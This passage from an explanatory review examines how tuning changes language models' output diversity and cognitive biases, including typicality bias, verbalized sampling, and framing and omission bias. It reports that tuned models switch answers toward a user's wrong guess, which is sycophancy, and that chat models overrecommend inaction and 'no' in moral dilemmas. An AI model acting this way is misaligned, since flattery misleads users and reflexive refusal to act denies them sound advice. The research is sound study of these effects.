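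This is pure sharpening only among responses with the same r_true. Suppose a model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and α/β is 1.5, so γ = 2.5. The probabilities become 72%, 20% and 7%. Now suppose the third joke is better, enough to multiply its weight by 10. The probabilities become 44%, 12% and 44%, so the least typical joke is now about as likely as the most typical one. The ratio between the first two jokes is still the one given by γ = 2.5, because they are equally good.

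Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the effect. Skobelev and colleagues point out that a perfectly estimated reward would preserve the raters' bias.

### The HelpSteer ratings

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. For each response, they computed the average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then used logistic regression to predict which response in a pair was rated more helpful, based on the difference between the two responses' averages.

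The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An α of 0.57 means that if one response is more likely by 1 nat per token, raters find it more helpful 64% of the time. Most pairs differed by less than that. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above it raised the chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, α was 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

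This is good evidence that raters favoured likely text, but it doesn't show that they did so because the text was likely. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and a muddled response is probably both less likely and less helpful. Length could also matter, because token probabilities tend to rise as a response goes on, so longer responses tend to have higher averages, and raters may like them for being thorough. The regression didn't control for clarity, completeness or length, so α may partly measure real differences in quality that belong in r_true.

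### Why 0.57 does not give γ

Calculating γ from α = 0.57 and a typical β of 0.1 is wrong for several reasons. The result would be γ = 6.7, which turns a 60–40 lean into 94–6.

The most important is that the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens, while the regression used the average. For a response of N tokens, the average is the sum divided by N, so the exponent is

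γ = 1 + α/(Nβ).

With N = 200 and β = 0.1, γ is 1.03, which is barely any sharpening. With β = 0.001, the coefficient Anthropic used for its 2022 assistants, γ would be 3.85 if training reached the optimum. When responses differ in length, each length has its own γ.

The ratio α/β also depends on the units of the reward. The regression measures α in log-odds of the raters' choices. A reward model fitted to those choices starts out in the same units, but a developer may rescale its scores before reinforcement learning. Doubling every score doubles α/β, even though the raters have not changed.

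The reference model is also usually an SFT model, whereas the estimates of α concern the probabilities of a base model. If raters' taste follows the base model, the result for two answers is

tuned log-odds = SFT log-odds + (α/β) × base log-odds + quality difference/β.

If SFT has reversed the base model's lean, typicality bias would pull the model back towards the base model's answer, weakening the SFT model's lean before strengthening any other. The formula amounts to sharpening only if SFT left the relevant probabilities roughly unchanged, and in Olmo 3 most of the loss of diversity happened during SFT.

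### Other preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checked how often a base model gave the preferred response the higher probability. Across five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, this happened in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The lowest figure came from TL;DR, where people compared summaries, and with 2,500 pairs it is too close to 50% to count as a bias.

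These checks are weaker than the HelpSteer test because they don't hold quality constant. A base model that had learned anything about good writing would agree with raters more than half the time, even if raters had no preference for typical text. GPT-4, not people, labelled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, and agreement there was between 57.5% and 60.2%. So the pattern isn't specific to human psychology, although GPT-4 could have learned the preference from the raters whose judgments were used to train it.

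### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling as a remedy, which requires no retraining. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then picks from the list, instead of asking for one joke many times.

They tested it on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses per prompt from each method. The table gives the embedding distance as a percentage, averaged over the models.

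| | One answer at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those requested one at a time. But asking for a list without probabilities achieved about 60% of that gain on stories, two thirds on poems and almost 90% on jokes. Asking for probabilities seemed to help more when people judged the diversity. On a scale from 1 to 4, stories scored 2.74 when requested one at a time, 2.76 in a list and 3.06 in a list with probabilities. That comparison used only 30 pairs of stories per method.

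*Verbalized Sampling* also reports that the method recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This figure comes from Tülu 3 70B, whose base model had a diversity score of 22.5%. After DPO, the model scored 5.3% when prompted for one answer at a time and about 15% with verbalized sampling. The 66.8% is the score with verbalized sampling as a share of the base model's score. The method regained a little over half of the diversity lost in tuning.

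A higher diversity score doesn't mean the method recovered the base model's distribution. Six rolls of a fair die show about four different numbers on average, while a list of its faces shows all six. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, which raises diversity whether or not the frequencies are right.

In the closest thing to a test of recovery, Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state and compared the answers with how often each state appears as an answer in RedPajama, a large collection of web text. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.54 for single answers, 0.44 for a list of all the states and 0.14 for written probabilities. A complete list contains each state once, so unlike written probabilities, it can't show that California is more common than Vermont. The written probabilities matched the web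 frequencies fairly well, but this was one easy question, and the comparison was with web text rather than GPT-4.1's base model.

### No clear advantage over a list

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking the model to list all possible answers. They measured diversity coverage, which is the total quality of the distinct answers in a set divided by the highest possible total. The table shows the scores for 50 answers. The two requests were worded almost identically, except that verbalized sampling also asked for probabilities.

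| | List all answers | List all, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fixed set of answers | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Llama 8B, fixed set of answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, open-ended questions | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| Llama 8B, open-ended questions | 10.0% | 9.2% |

The original verbalized-sampling prompt, which puts the request in a system message, scored even lower in all four rows. The probabilities don't seem to be the reason, because the same system message without them scored about the same as the original or up to 7 points lower. How one asks for the list apparently matters more than whether one asks for probabilities.

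The studies differ enough that both could be right. Liu and colleagues asked for every answer rather than five, and scored them on quality as well as difference. But the advantage of verbalized sampling over a list was modest in the first study and mostly absent in the second, so it's probably not robust. Liu and colleagues also found that answers got worse further down the list. In *UnpredictaBench* (2026), lists generally brought models' random draws closer to the target distribution but made Llama-3.2-1B's worse.

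### Sharpening or a change of context

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains from verbalized sampling to different prompts collapsing to different modes. A fully collapsed model gives the single most likely response to any prompt. If asked for five jokes instead of one, it would write the same list every time, but it could still score well on diversity because the jokes within the list can differ. Verbalized sampling can therefore succeed even when a model is strongly sharpened.

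They also prove that a list with probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution if the model writes down the right probabilities. The proof doesn't show that models actually do so.

The results are equally compatible with other causes of narrowing. A reward for one particular joke, or SFT on data with few jokes, could narrow the single answers without removing the model's knowledge of other jokes. Jang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the contrast between single answers and lists doesn't depend on preference tuning or on recovering anything from pretraining. GPT-4o's single answers collapsed even though it only had to copy a distribution stated in its prompt. Their average total variation distance from that distribution was 0.52, compared with 0.03 when the model listed examples or wrote out the probabilities.

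Jang and colleagues also compared models before and after tuning. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, which its developers describe as tuned without RLHF, the distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45. For OLMo 2, it was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Every stage made single draws worse, including the stages without rater comparisons. The fact that prompting can recover the alternatives is therefore good evidence that tuned models retain information about them, but weak evidence about why the models stopped giving them.

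Written probabilities also may not match the model's own leanings, because asking for a list of probabilities is different from asking for one answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared a model's single choices of travel destination with the distribution it wrote out over destinations. The gap between the two was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0, and the paper interprets the single choices as the model's pick and the written probabilities as its beliefs. A model could likewise write that 60% of people would answer "yes" to a dilemma and still answer "no" itself every time.

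A better test would give the base and tuned models the same request for a list and measure how much each model's lists vary from one call to the next. If tuning sharpens the distribution, the tuned model's lists should vary less than the base model's. Zhang and colleagues pooled 30 answers from six lists of five, so their scores combine variation within lists and variation between lists.

### When sharpening is a rater bias

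On the typicality-bias account, sharpening the base model and transferring the raters' bias are the same process. The reward includes the term α ln π_ref only because raters prefer typical text. In log-odds, this term adds a shift of α/β times the base model's lean, which can't be distinguished from γ using only base and tuned answers.

Raters may prefer an answer because it sounds familiar, or because they hold the opinion that most of the base model's training text expresses. Rewording the answers would help separate these explanations. If raters like familiar text, they should prefer a common phrasing of an unpopular opinion to an odd phrasing of the same opinion. If they care only about the opinion, phrasing should make little difference, and the reward should still be higher for the popular opinion when both sides are phrased equally well.

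### From jokes to judgments

Typicality bias has the most influence when the candidates are about equally good, as many jokes are. Raters usually don't consider the two answers to a moral dilemma equally good. If γ is 2.5 and the base model answers "yes" 60% of the time, a quality term of −2 in log-odds brings "yes" down to 27%. The raters' view of the right answer would then outweigh the typicality bias.

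Raters can disagree in ways that make the average quality difference zero even if no individual rater is indifferent. But the bias has less effect on raters' choices when their opinions are strong. Suppose typicality adds 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing "yes". Indifferent raters would choose it 55% of the time. If half the raters would otherwise choose "yes" 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, the same bias would raise the overall share of "yes" choices from 50% to only about 51%.

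The verdict is also a small part of what raters read. If a model leans 60–40 toward "yes", the two verdicts differ by 0.41 nats, which changes the average log-probability of a 200-token response by 0.002 nats per token. With α = 0.57, that would raise the chance that raters prefer the "yes" response from 50% to 50.03%. At β = 0.1, the tuned model would say "yes" 60.3% of the time instead of 60%. The change could still be large if β were very small, and one verdict may lead to a more fluent explanation than the other. Without either effect, the model would have to learn from long responses that raters prefer typical text, then generalize this to one-word answers. That is possible, but the HelpSteer ratings don't test it.

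Zhang and colleagues' closest experiment to a judgment task simulated people deciding how much to donate to a charity. They compared the simulated donations with real ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It averaged 0.39 for single answers, 0.29 for lists and 0.20 for the better version of verbalized sampling. The average error per conversation fell only from $0.65 to $0.63. Prompting therefore made the overall spread of decisions more realistic but hardly improved predictions of how much each person would give. The experiment also doesn't show whether typicality bias had narrowed the decisions in the first place.

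To test whether the result extends to judgments, researchers would need pairs of responses that reach opposite verdicts in equally fluent prose, along with the raters' own opinions on each dilemma. They could then estimate α for the verdict alone. More directly, they could subtract the typicality term from the reward, retrain the model and see whether its judgment biases still grow. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model this way, even for jokes, so their case that typicality bias causes mode collapse rests on the derivation and the ratings.

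## Framing, certainty and belief biases before and after tuning

Several teams have asked base models and their tuned versions the same judgment questions. Tuning often produced a strong bias where the base model's score had been close to zero, and sometimes the bias was the opposite of the human one. Both results are hard to reconcile with strict sharpening, partly because some of the scores count only the model's most probable answer to each question, which sharpening doesn't change.

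### Three biases and their test items

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapted three classic experiments on people. Each experiment pairs a neutral control question with a treatment question that adds something irrelevant.

The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure gains. The control question offers a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment question multiplies both chances by four, so the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Someone who maximizes expected utility should pick the same option both times, however cautious they are. Many people instead choose the $4,000 gamble in the control question and the sure $3,000 in the treatment question.

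The decoy effect occurs when people's choice between two options changes after a third is added that is clearly worse than one of them. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. A third phone, at $440 with a rating of 50, is worse than the second on both price and quality, but better than the first on quality. Nobody should buy the third phone, but adding it makes people more likely to choose the second.

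Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. "All zint are thade. Some thade are snaff. So some zint are snaff" is invalid, and people can usually see that. "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent. So some diamonds are transparent" has the same form, but more people accept it.

The bias score is the share of treatment questions on which the model picks a target option, minus the same share for control questions. The target is the sure gain in the certainty test and the phone that beats the decoy in the decoy test. In the belief bias test, the target is the correct answer, and the treatment questions are valid arguments with believable conclusions or invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. If a model recognizes 90% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but 40% of valid arguments about invented things, its score is 0.50.

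### Scores before and after tuning

The table combines these results with those that *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports for OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The GPT-3 column lists results for the base model davinci, then text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003.

| | T5-11B | OLMo-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.67 |
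| Belief, valid arguments | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.04 → −0.32 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.00 → 0.19 → 0.21 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.04 → 0.55 → 0.65 |
| Decoy favours dearer product | 0.02 → −0.18 | not tested | 0.03 → 0.24 | −0.15 → −0.13 → −0.02 |
| Decoy favours cheaper product | −0.15 → 0.20 | not tested | −0.05 → −0.03 | −0.17 → −0.08 → 0.08 |

The tuned T5, OLMo and Mistral models had only instruction tuning, not preference tuning, so neither a reward model nor a typicality bias in comparisons of responses could have caused their scores.

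Only the GPT-3 column provides evidence about preference tuning. The certainty score rose from 0.24 in text-davinci-002 to 0.67 in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. But OpenAI disclosed too little to show that RLHF was the only difference between the two models. The column's first step, to text-davinci-002, is even weaker evidence because that model came from a different base model.

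Flan-T5, the tuned T5 model, has a negative decoy score partly because of a ceiling effect. It chose the more expensive product nearly 100% of the time without a decoy, so adding a decoy could hardly raise that share. Sometimes it switched to the decoy itself, which is a different mistake from the decoy bias.

### What an average near zero can hide

Sharpening can't reverse a bias on a single two-option question, but it can change the sign of an average over many questions, as with the law-school admissions test.

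Suppose a base model is nearly undecided on half the questions and strongly favours the target on the other half. The irrelevant detail pushes the two halves in opposite directions:

| | Undecided half, control → treatment | Other half, control → treatment | Average bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45% → 55% | 95% → 79% | −0.03 |
| γ = 2.5 | 38% → 62% | 99.9% → 96% | 0.11 |
| γ = 10 | 12% → 88% | 100% → 100% | 0.38 |

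An even larger γ would bring the score to 0.50. Sharpening could thus turn −0.03 into 0.50, the same two scores T5 has for valid arguments, without reversing any individual lean.

That explanation works only if the score averages probabilities, but Itzhak and colleagues counted top answers. By that count, the base model in the example already scores 0.50, because the target moves from second place to first on half the questions and stays first on the rest. Sharpening would not change that score.

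They tested the two kinds of model differently. For tuned models, they took the answer generated by greedy decoding. For base models, they compared each listed answer's probability after the question with its probability after the bare prompt "Answer:", to correct for answers that are likely in any context. The correction can change which answer ranks first, so it may account for part of the gap, but they found similar results when they applied it to tuned models in a small test. If sharpening acted on both prompts, it would also multiply the corrected log-odds by γ, and the same answer would still rank first. Strict sharpening is therefore a poor explanation for T5's jump.

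A simpler explanation is that the base models could barely do the task, and a model seems to need some competence before it can show these biases. T5 scored 23.0% on MMLU and OLMo 28.6%, when guessing would give 25%. On the decoy questions, davinci picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. A model that calls every argument valid gets a belief score of zero, since it treats believable and invented conclusions alike. As the GPT-3 models got better at judging arguments, their belief scores rose.

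Mistral provides the best evidence that a bias can be present but hidden. When the prompt included a few examples of unrelated choices, such as between a white and a black shirt, the base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, close to the tuned model's 0.29 without examples. The base model apparently had the whole bias already and needed only a prompt that showed it how to answer. The other base models still scored low with examples, so this doesn't explain every case.

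### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tried to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the tuning data. They tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own instruction data and on each other's. OLMo's data was Tulu 2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5's was Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They tuned each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, producing 12 models.

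They measured 32 biases, 30 of them from a benchmark of management decisions. In the benchmark's anchoring test, the control question asks how much of the testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The treatment question first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%.

The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a vector and grouped the vectors in two ways, by pretrained model and by tuning data. They compared the groupings using the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model and 0.028 for grouping by tuning data. Grouping by pretrained model also scored higher, 0.096 against 0.014, for six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, this time using scores for individual scenarios.

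Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining. The order of the two scores supports this conclusion, but a silhouette score of 0.104 means that the groups overlap heavily. T5 and OLMo also differ in size and architecture, so the separation between them may not come from pretraining data. The 12 models were tuned with LoRA, which may preserve more of the base model's habits than full fine-tuning would.

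Some bias scores depended heavily on the random seed used in tuning. Three OLMo models tuned on the same Tulu data with different seeds had status-quo scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so a before-and-after comparison based on a single training run can easily get the direction wrong.

T5's belief score also shrank, from 0.50 to 0.09, 0.11 and 0.11 across three seeds, when the researchers retrained it on a reduced version of Flan with 350,000 examples instead of 15 million. Tuning it on Tulu gave an average of 0.08. OLMo's score went from −0.32 to −0.20 on Tulu and −0.23 on Flan. The direction of the bias depended on the pretrained model rather than the tuning data, but the size of T5's bias depended heavily on how the researchers tuned it.

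Inheritance from pretraining is consistent with sharpening, but about equally consistent with a reward shift or ordinary imitation. The tuned models also don't seem to have inherited a visible lean. T5's score went from slightly negative to positive and OLMo's from slightly positive to negative, and neither starting score differed significantly from zero.

The framing results have a similar gap because the published before-and-after scores don't include framing, so we can't tell whether tuning amplified it. The framing effect is a change of judgment when only the description changes, as when a treatment with a "90% survival rate" seems better than one with a "10% mortality rate". OLMo's framing scores averaged 0.52 after tuning on Tulu and 0.47 after Flan, while T5's averaged 0.13 and 0.11. The order reversed in the developers' own tuned versions, which scored 0.35 for OLMo and 0.44 for T5,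 and this weakens the case that pretraining explains the difference.

Newer models may show framing effects opposite to those seen in people. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models from four training pipelines and found that anchoring went in the same direction as in people, while four of the other five biases leaned in the opposite direction in every model. The evidence from individual items was firm only for framing. If the base models behind these systems had shown the human framing effect on the same two-option questions, sharpening could not have reversed it.

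### Biases that appear in the chat format

Bias can appear to increase after tuning if the base model can't handle the prompt format. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's wrong guess (a test of sycophancy) or an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the cued one.

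In chat format, tuning seemed to increase this switching in four of six models. But four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to switch away from. In plain text, which both base and tuned models can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four models that had shown it. Across all six pairs, tuning significantly reduced plain-text switching in four and increased it in one, OLMo 2, from 33% to 43%. That increase was not significant when the researchers scored generated text instead of letter probabilities.

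Very little tuning was enough to bring out the bias in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. The model then switched at least as often as one given full SFT on 939,000 examples. This supports the idea that tuning can expose an existing bias by changing the context in which the model answers, without a γ above 1.

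Their comparison of later training stages tests sharpening more directly. Between DPO and the final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the cue's effect on the probability of the wrong option grew in 12 of 13 tests, 11 of them significantly. Confidence on the same questions without a cue didn't change reliably. A single γ above 1 should have raised that confidence too, unless the models were already almost certain, so the growth is hard to attribute to general sharpening. Human preferences are also an unlikely cause, since that stage rewarded correct answers.

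### Survey wording and misspelled questions

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested Llama 2 base and chat models for biases known from survey research. They took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center and changed them in five ways that sway people and with three kinds of misspelling that don't. They gave every model the same prompt template and sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, which removes two of the usual confounds, differences in prompt format and in temperature.

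The chat models responded less than the base models to biasing changes in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The table gives the average effects for some of these comparisons, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean a change in the same direction as people's, except in the last row, where people would show no change.

| | 7B base | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B chat | 70B base | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
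| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | −60 | −7 | −55 | −7 | −42 | 4 |
| Options in reverse order | 25 | −10 | 46 | −9 | 5 | −0.5 |
| No middle option | 1 | 20 | −3 | 21 | 12 | 26 |
| Misspellings in the "allow" questions | −5 to −10 | −16 to −25 | −6 to −9 | −16 to −23 | −6 to 2 | −1 to −16 |

People are usually more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. The base models showed a very large effect in the opposite direction, but the wording may have had little to do with it. "Yes" was option A in both versions, so a model that always answered A would score −100. The effect was also largest on questions where the base models were most certain (entropy and effect size correlated at −0.71 to −0.79), as one would expect if they were strongly biased toward option A. Tuning may have reduced this bias rather than made the models less sensitive to the word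 "forbid".

Misspellings affected the chat models more, with effects that were larger in 23 of 29 settings and 81% larger on average. These figures somewhat overstate the evidence, because two of the five biases share the same questions and have identical results for misspellings. The pattern also comes mainly from the 7B and 13B models, as few effects at 70B were significant.

Sharpening can explain some of these changes, such as a larger effect of typos on a nearly undecided model and the stronger reaction to a missing middle option. Suppose a base model gives five options 10%, 25%, 40%, 15% and 10%. Removing the middle option raises the combined share of the two moderate answers from 40% to 67%. After sharpening, their share rises from 27% to 86%, because more of the probability was on the middle option.

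Sharpening can also shrink a wording effect if both versions already lean the same way. For example, a gap between 80% and 95% can become one between 97% and 99.9%. But any gap of more than 50 points must span 50%, and sharpening widens gaps that do. Even with the most favourable mix of questions, sharpening could not reduce the 7B model's average gap of 60 points to less than about 21. The chat model's gap was 7, although an average over only 40 questions is uncertain.

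The "allow" questions are the strongest evidence here against sharpening alone as the explanation. On the same questions, tuning made the 7B and 13B models respond much less to a change of wording and two to three times as much to misspellings. Sharpening would multiply both kinds of change in log-odds by the same γ, so tuning more likely altered how the models reacted to each change.

Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the differences to RLHF, but the chat models had also been through supervised fine-tuning. Instruction tuning alone can apparently remove the large "forbid" effect, which went from −42 in Llama 2 70B to 7 in Solar, an instruction-tuned version of that model.

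### Predicting what people choose

If tuning mainly exaggerated human biases that the base model had learned, a tuned model and its base model should still predict the same human choices as most likely. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. They gave each model the transcript up to a participant's choice and recorded the probability it assigned to that choice.

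Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted human behavior better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The average difference was 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning tasks and 0.18 for language tasks, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

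The measure, the average of −log p over the human responses, penalizes overconfidence. If 70% of people choose A and a model predicts exactly that, sharpening with γ = 2.5 raises its average loss from 0.61 to 0.75 nats. Binz and colleagues do not report adjusting the temperature, so sharpening could have caused much of the difference.

The researchers checked whether sharpening could have caused all of the loss. On experiments with discrete choices, they measured how often each model's top prediction matched the person's choice. Sharpening wouldn't change this accuracy, but the tuned models were also less accurate, so tuning must have changed some of the top predictions. The prompt format doesn't explain the difference, since the main results used no chat template for any model, and adding one made the tuned models worse. Fitting one temperature per tuned model would show how much of the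 loss remains after correcting for overconfidence.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, by Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), used a measure that depends less on confidence: the correlation between the probability a model gave a choice and what people chose. It compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models. In bargaining, persuasion and other games with several rounds, the base model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. The advantage persisted when both models got plain text or both got the chat template.

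Tuned models predicted people's choices better than base models did when people had no history to react to. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, they won 61 comparisons to 32 on the first round but lost 4 to 82 on later rounds. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart suggest that tuning moves predictions towards textbook behaviour, which describes people fairly well in simple decisions but misses retaliation and reciprocity. Consistent with this, the tuned models' predictions in one-shot games correlated more strongly with the game-theoretic equilibrium, at 0.41 against 0.28 for base models.

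Uniform sharpening probably wouldn't produce this split, because it changes correlations only slightly. But it could explain why a tuned model might predict lottery choices better by correlation and worse by likelihood. The model could rank the lotteries more like people do and still be far too certain about each one.

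## Omission and yes–no biases in moral dilemmas

In moral dilemmas, chat models recommend inaction more often than people do, and many are also biased towards answering "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found both biases in the chat version of Llama 3.1 but not in the pretrained version. Tuning therefore probably caused them, but the comparison doesn't show whether it amplified a slight existing bias or introduced a new one. Later work suggests that a bias towards "no" can combine several effects, some of which cancel each other out.

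### Inaction and the word "no"

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal harm caused by action. A yes–no bias is a preference for one of those two words, regardless of what it means as an answer to the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it.

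In Study 1, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, the chat version of Llama 3.1 and a representative US sample of 285 people. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether a household should save water in a drought. The models were more inclined to inaction than people on the moral dilemmas and more altruistic on the other problems. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a rule.

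Study 2, with 474 new participants, compared logically equivalent wordings of the dilemmas. The omission bias appeared again, and most of the models also leaned towards "no", but people did not. Study 3 replicated both biases with 491 people and everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

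The largest gap 404 Media reports is about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing.

Sharpening could explain a gap that large only if the base model already had a fairly clear one. If we treat the averages as a single item and assume that a lean towards altruism and a lean towards inaction add up in log-odds, the two leans cancel when altruism requires action and add up to 4.89 when it doesn't, so each is 2.44. With γ = 2.5, each lean in the base model would have been 0.98, and the base model would have chosen the altruistic option 50% of the time when it required action and 88% when it didn't. Even with γ = 10, the base model would have needed a gap of 12 points.

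### Three versions of Llama 3.1

Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases: the pretrained model, the chat version, and Centaur, which its developers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the pretrained model and Centaur did not.

Neither the paper's abstract nor Dolan's account gives effect sizes for Study 4 or specifies whether it compared answer probabilities or answers sampled at matched temperatures. A small bias is easy to miss in sampled answers. Suppose the chat version endorses a course of action 35% of the time when doing so requires a "yes" and 65% when it requires a "no". If γ is 2.5, the pretrained model's figures would be 44% and 56%. Distinguishing that 12-point bias from zero would take about 130 sampled answers to each wording, and more if the dilemmas differ a lot,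 whereas answer probabilities would show it directly.

Since the pretrained and chat versions share the same pretraining, Study 4 is good evidence that tuning matters. Centaur's result suggests that whether fine-tuning produces these biases depends on the data. But it doesn't help much in deciding whether the biases come from sharpening or from a learned preference, because Centaur was trained to predict people's choices. That training doesn't reward a model for being more confident than the split in people's choices supports, and no raters rewarded Centaur for cautious answers.

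Maier attributes the biases to the effort to align the model with what "the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot". In the log-odds equation, a reward for caution would be a shift δ towards inaction. That would explain omission bias naturally, but the yes–no bias less naturally, because "no" sometimes commits the model to acting. The model would have to have learned, perhaps from examples of refusals, to treat the word "no" as safe. Meta used both SFT and DPO on the chat version, so the model could have learned caution by imitating examples in SFT, without the comparisons of responses used in DPO.

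The answer format could also explain the result, because a pretrained model that ignored the dilemma and picked a word at random would show no omission bias. Format can greatly affect even a tuned model's answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars and changed only the names of the options, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". With the letters, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed. Adding a few unrelated examples to the prompt brought out the certainty effect in the base version of Mistral, so the same method is worth trying on the pretrained Llama.

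### When "no" always means doing nothing

Some tests of omission bias can't distinguish it from a tendency to answer "no". *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 218 pairs of scenarios. In one version of a scenario, a friend is waiting for your instruction to euthanize a badly injured deer, and the question is whether you will give it. In the other, the friend is about to euthanize the deer, and the question is whether you will stop them. A model that answers "no" both times does nothing both times, although the outcomes are opposite. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, but a model that tends to answer "no" to any question would give the same answers. To separate the two, the test would also need a question to which "yes" means doing nothing, such as whether you will let the friend go ahead.

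Across eight tuned models, the share of pairs in which the model answered "no" to both versions ranged from 6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55% (Gemma 3 12B). The larger model had the lower rate in each of the three families with two sizes. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% at 8B and 11% at 70B. Gemini 2.0 Flash more often answered "yes" to both versions, doing so in 23% of pairs.

Sharpening could raise this score without any learned caution. If a base model independently answers "no" to each version 60% of the time, it answers "no" to both in 36% of pairs. Sharpening with γ = 2.5 raises that to 54% and lowers the share with two "yes" answers from 16% to 7%. A reward that added 0.61 to the log-odds of "no" would have the same effect.

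A recent study of climate advice by Wynes and others seems to have the same ambiguity. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that chatbots were on average 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping the current policy than changing it, and that the bias persists in the newest models. Its example questions ask either whether to implement a new policy or whether to repeal an existing one, and answering "no" to either keeps the current policy.

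### The lean towards "no" on other questions

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five instruction-tuned models for this bias and instead reported a lean towards answering "no". The models answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, such as whether a contract clause is valid.

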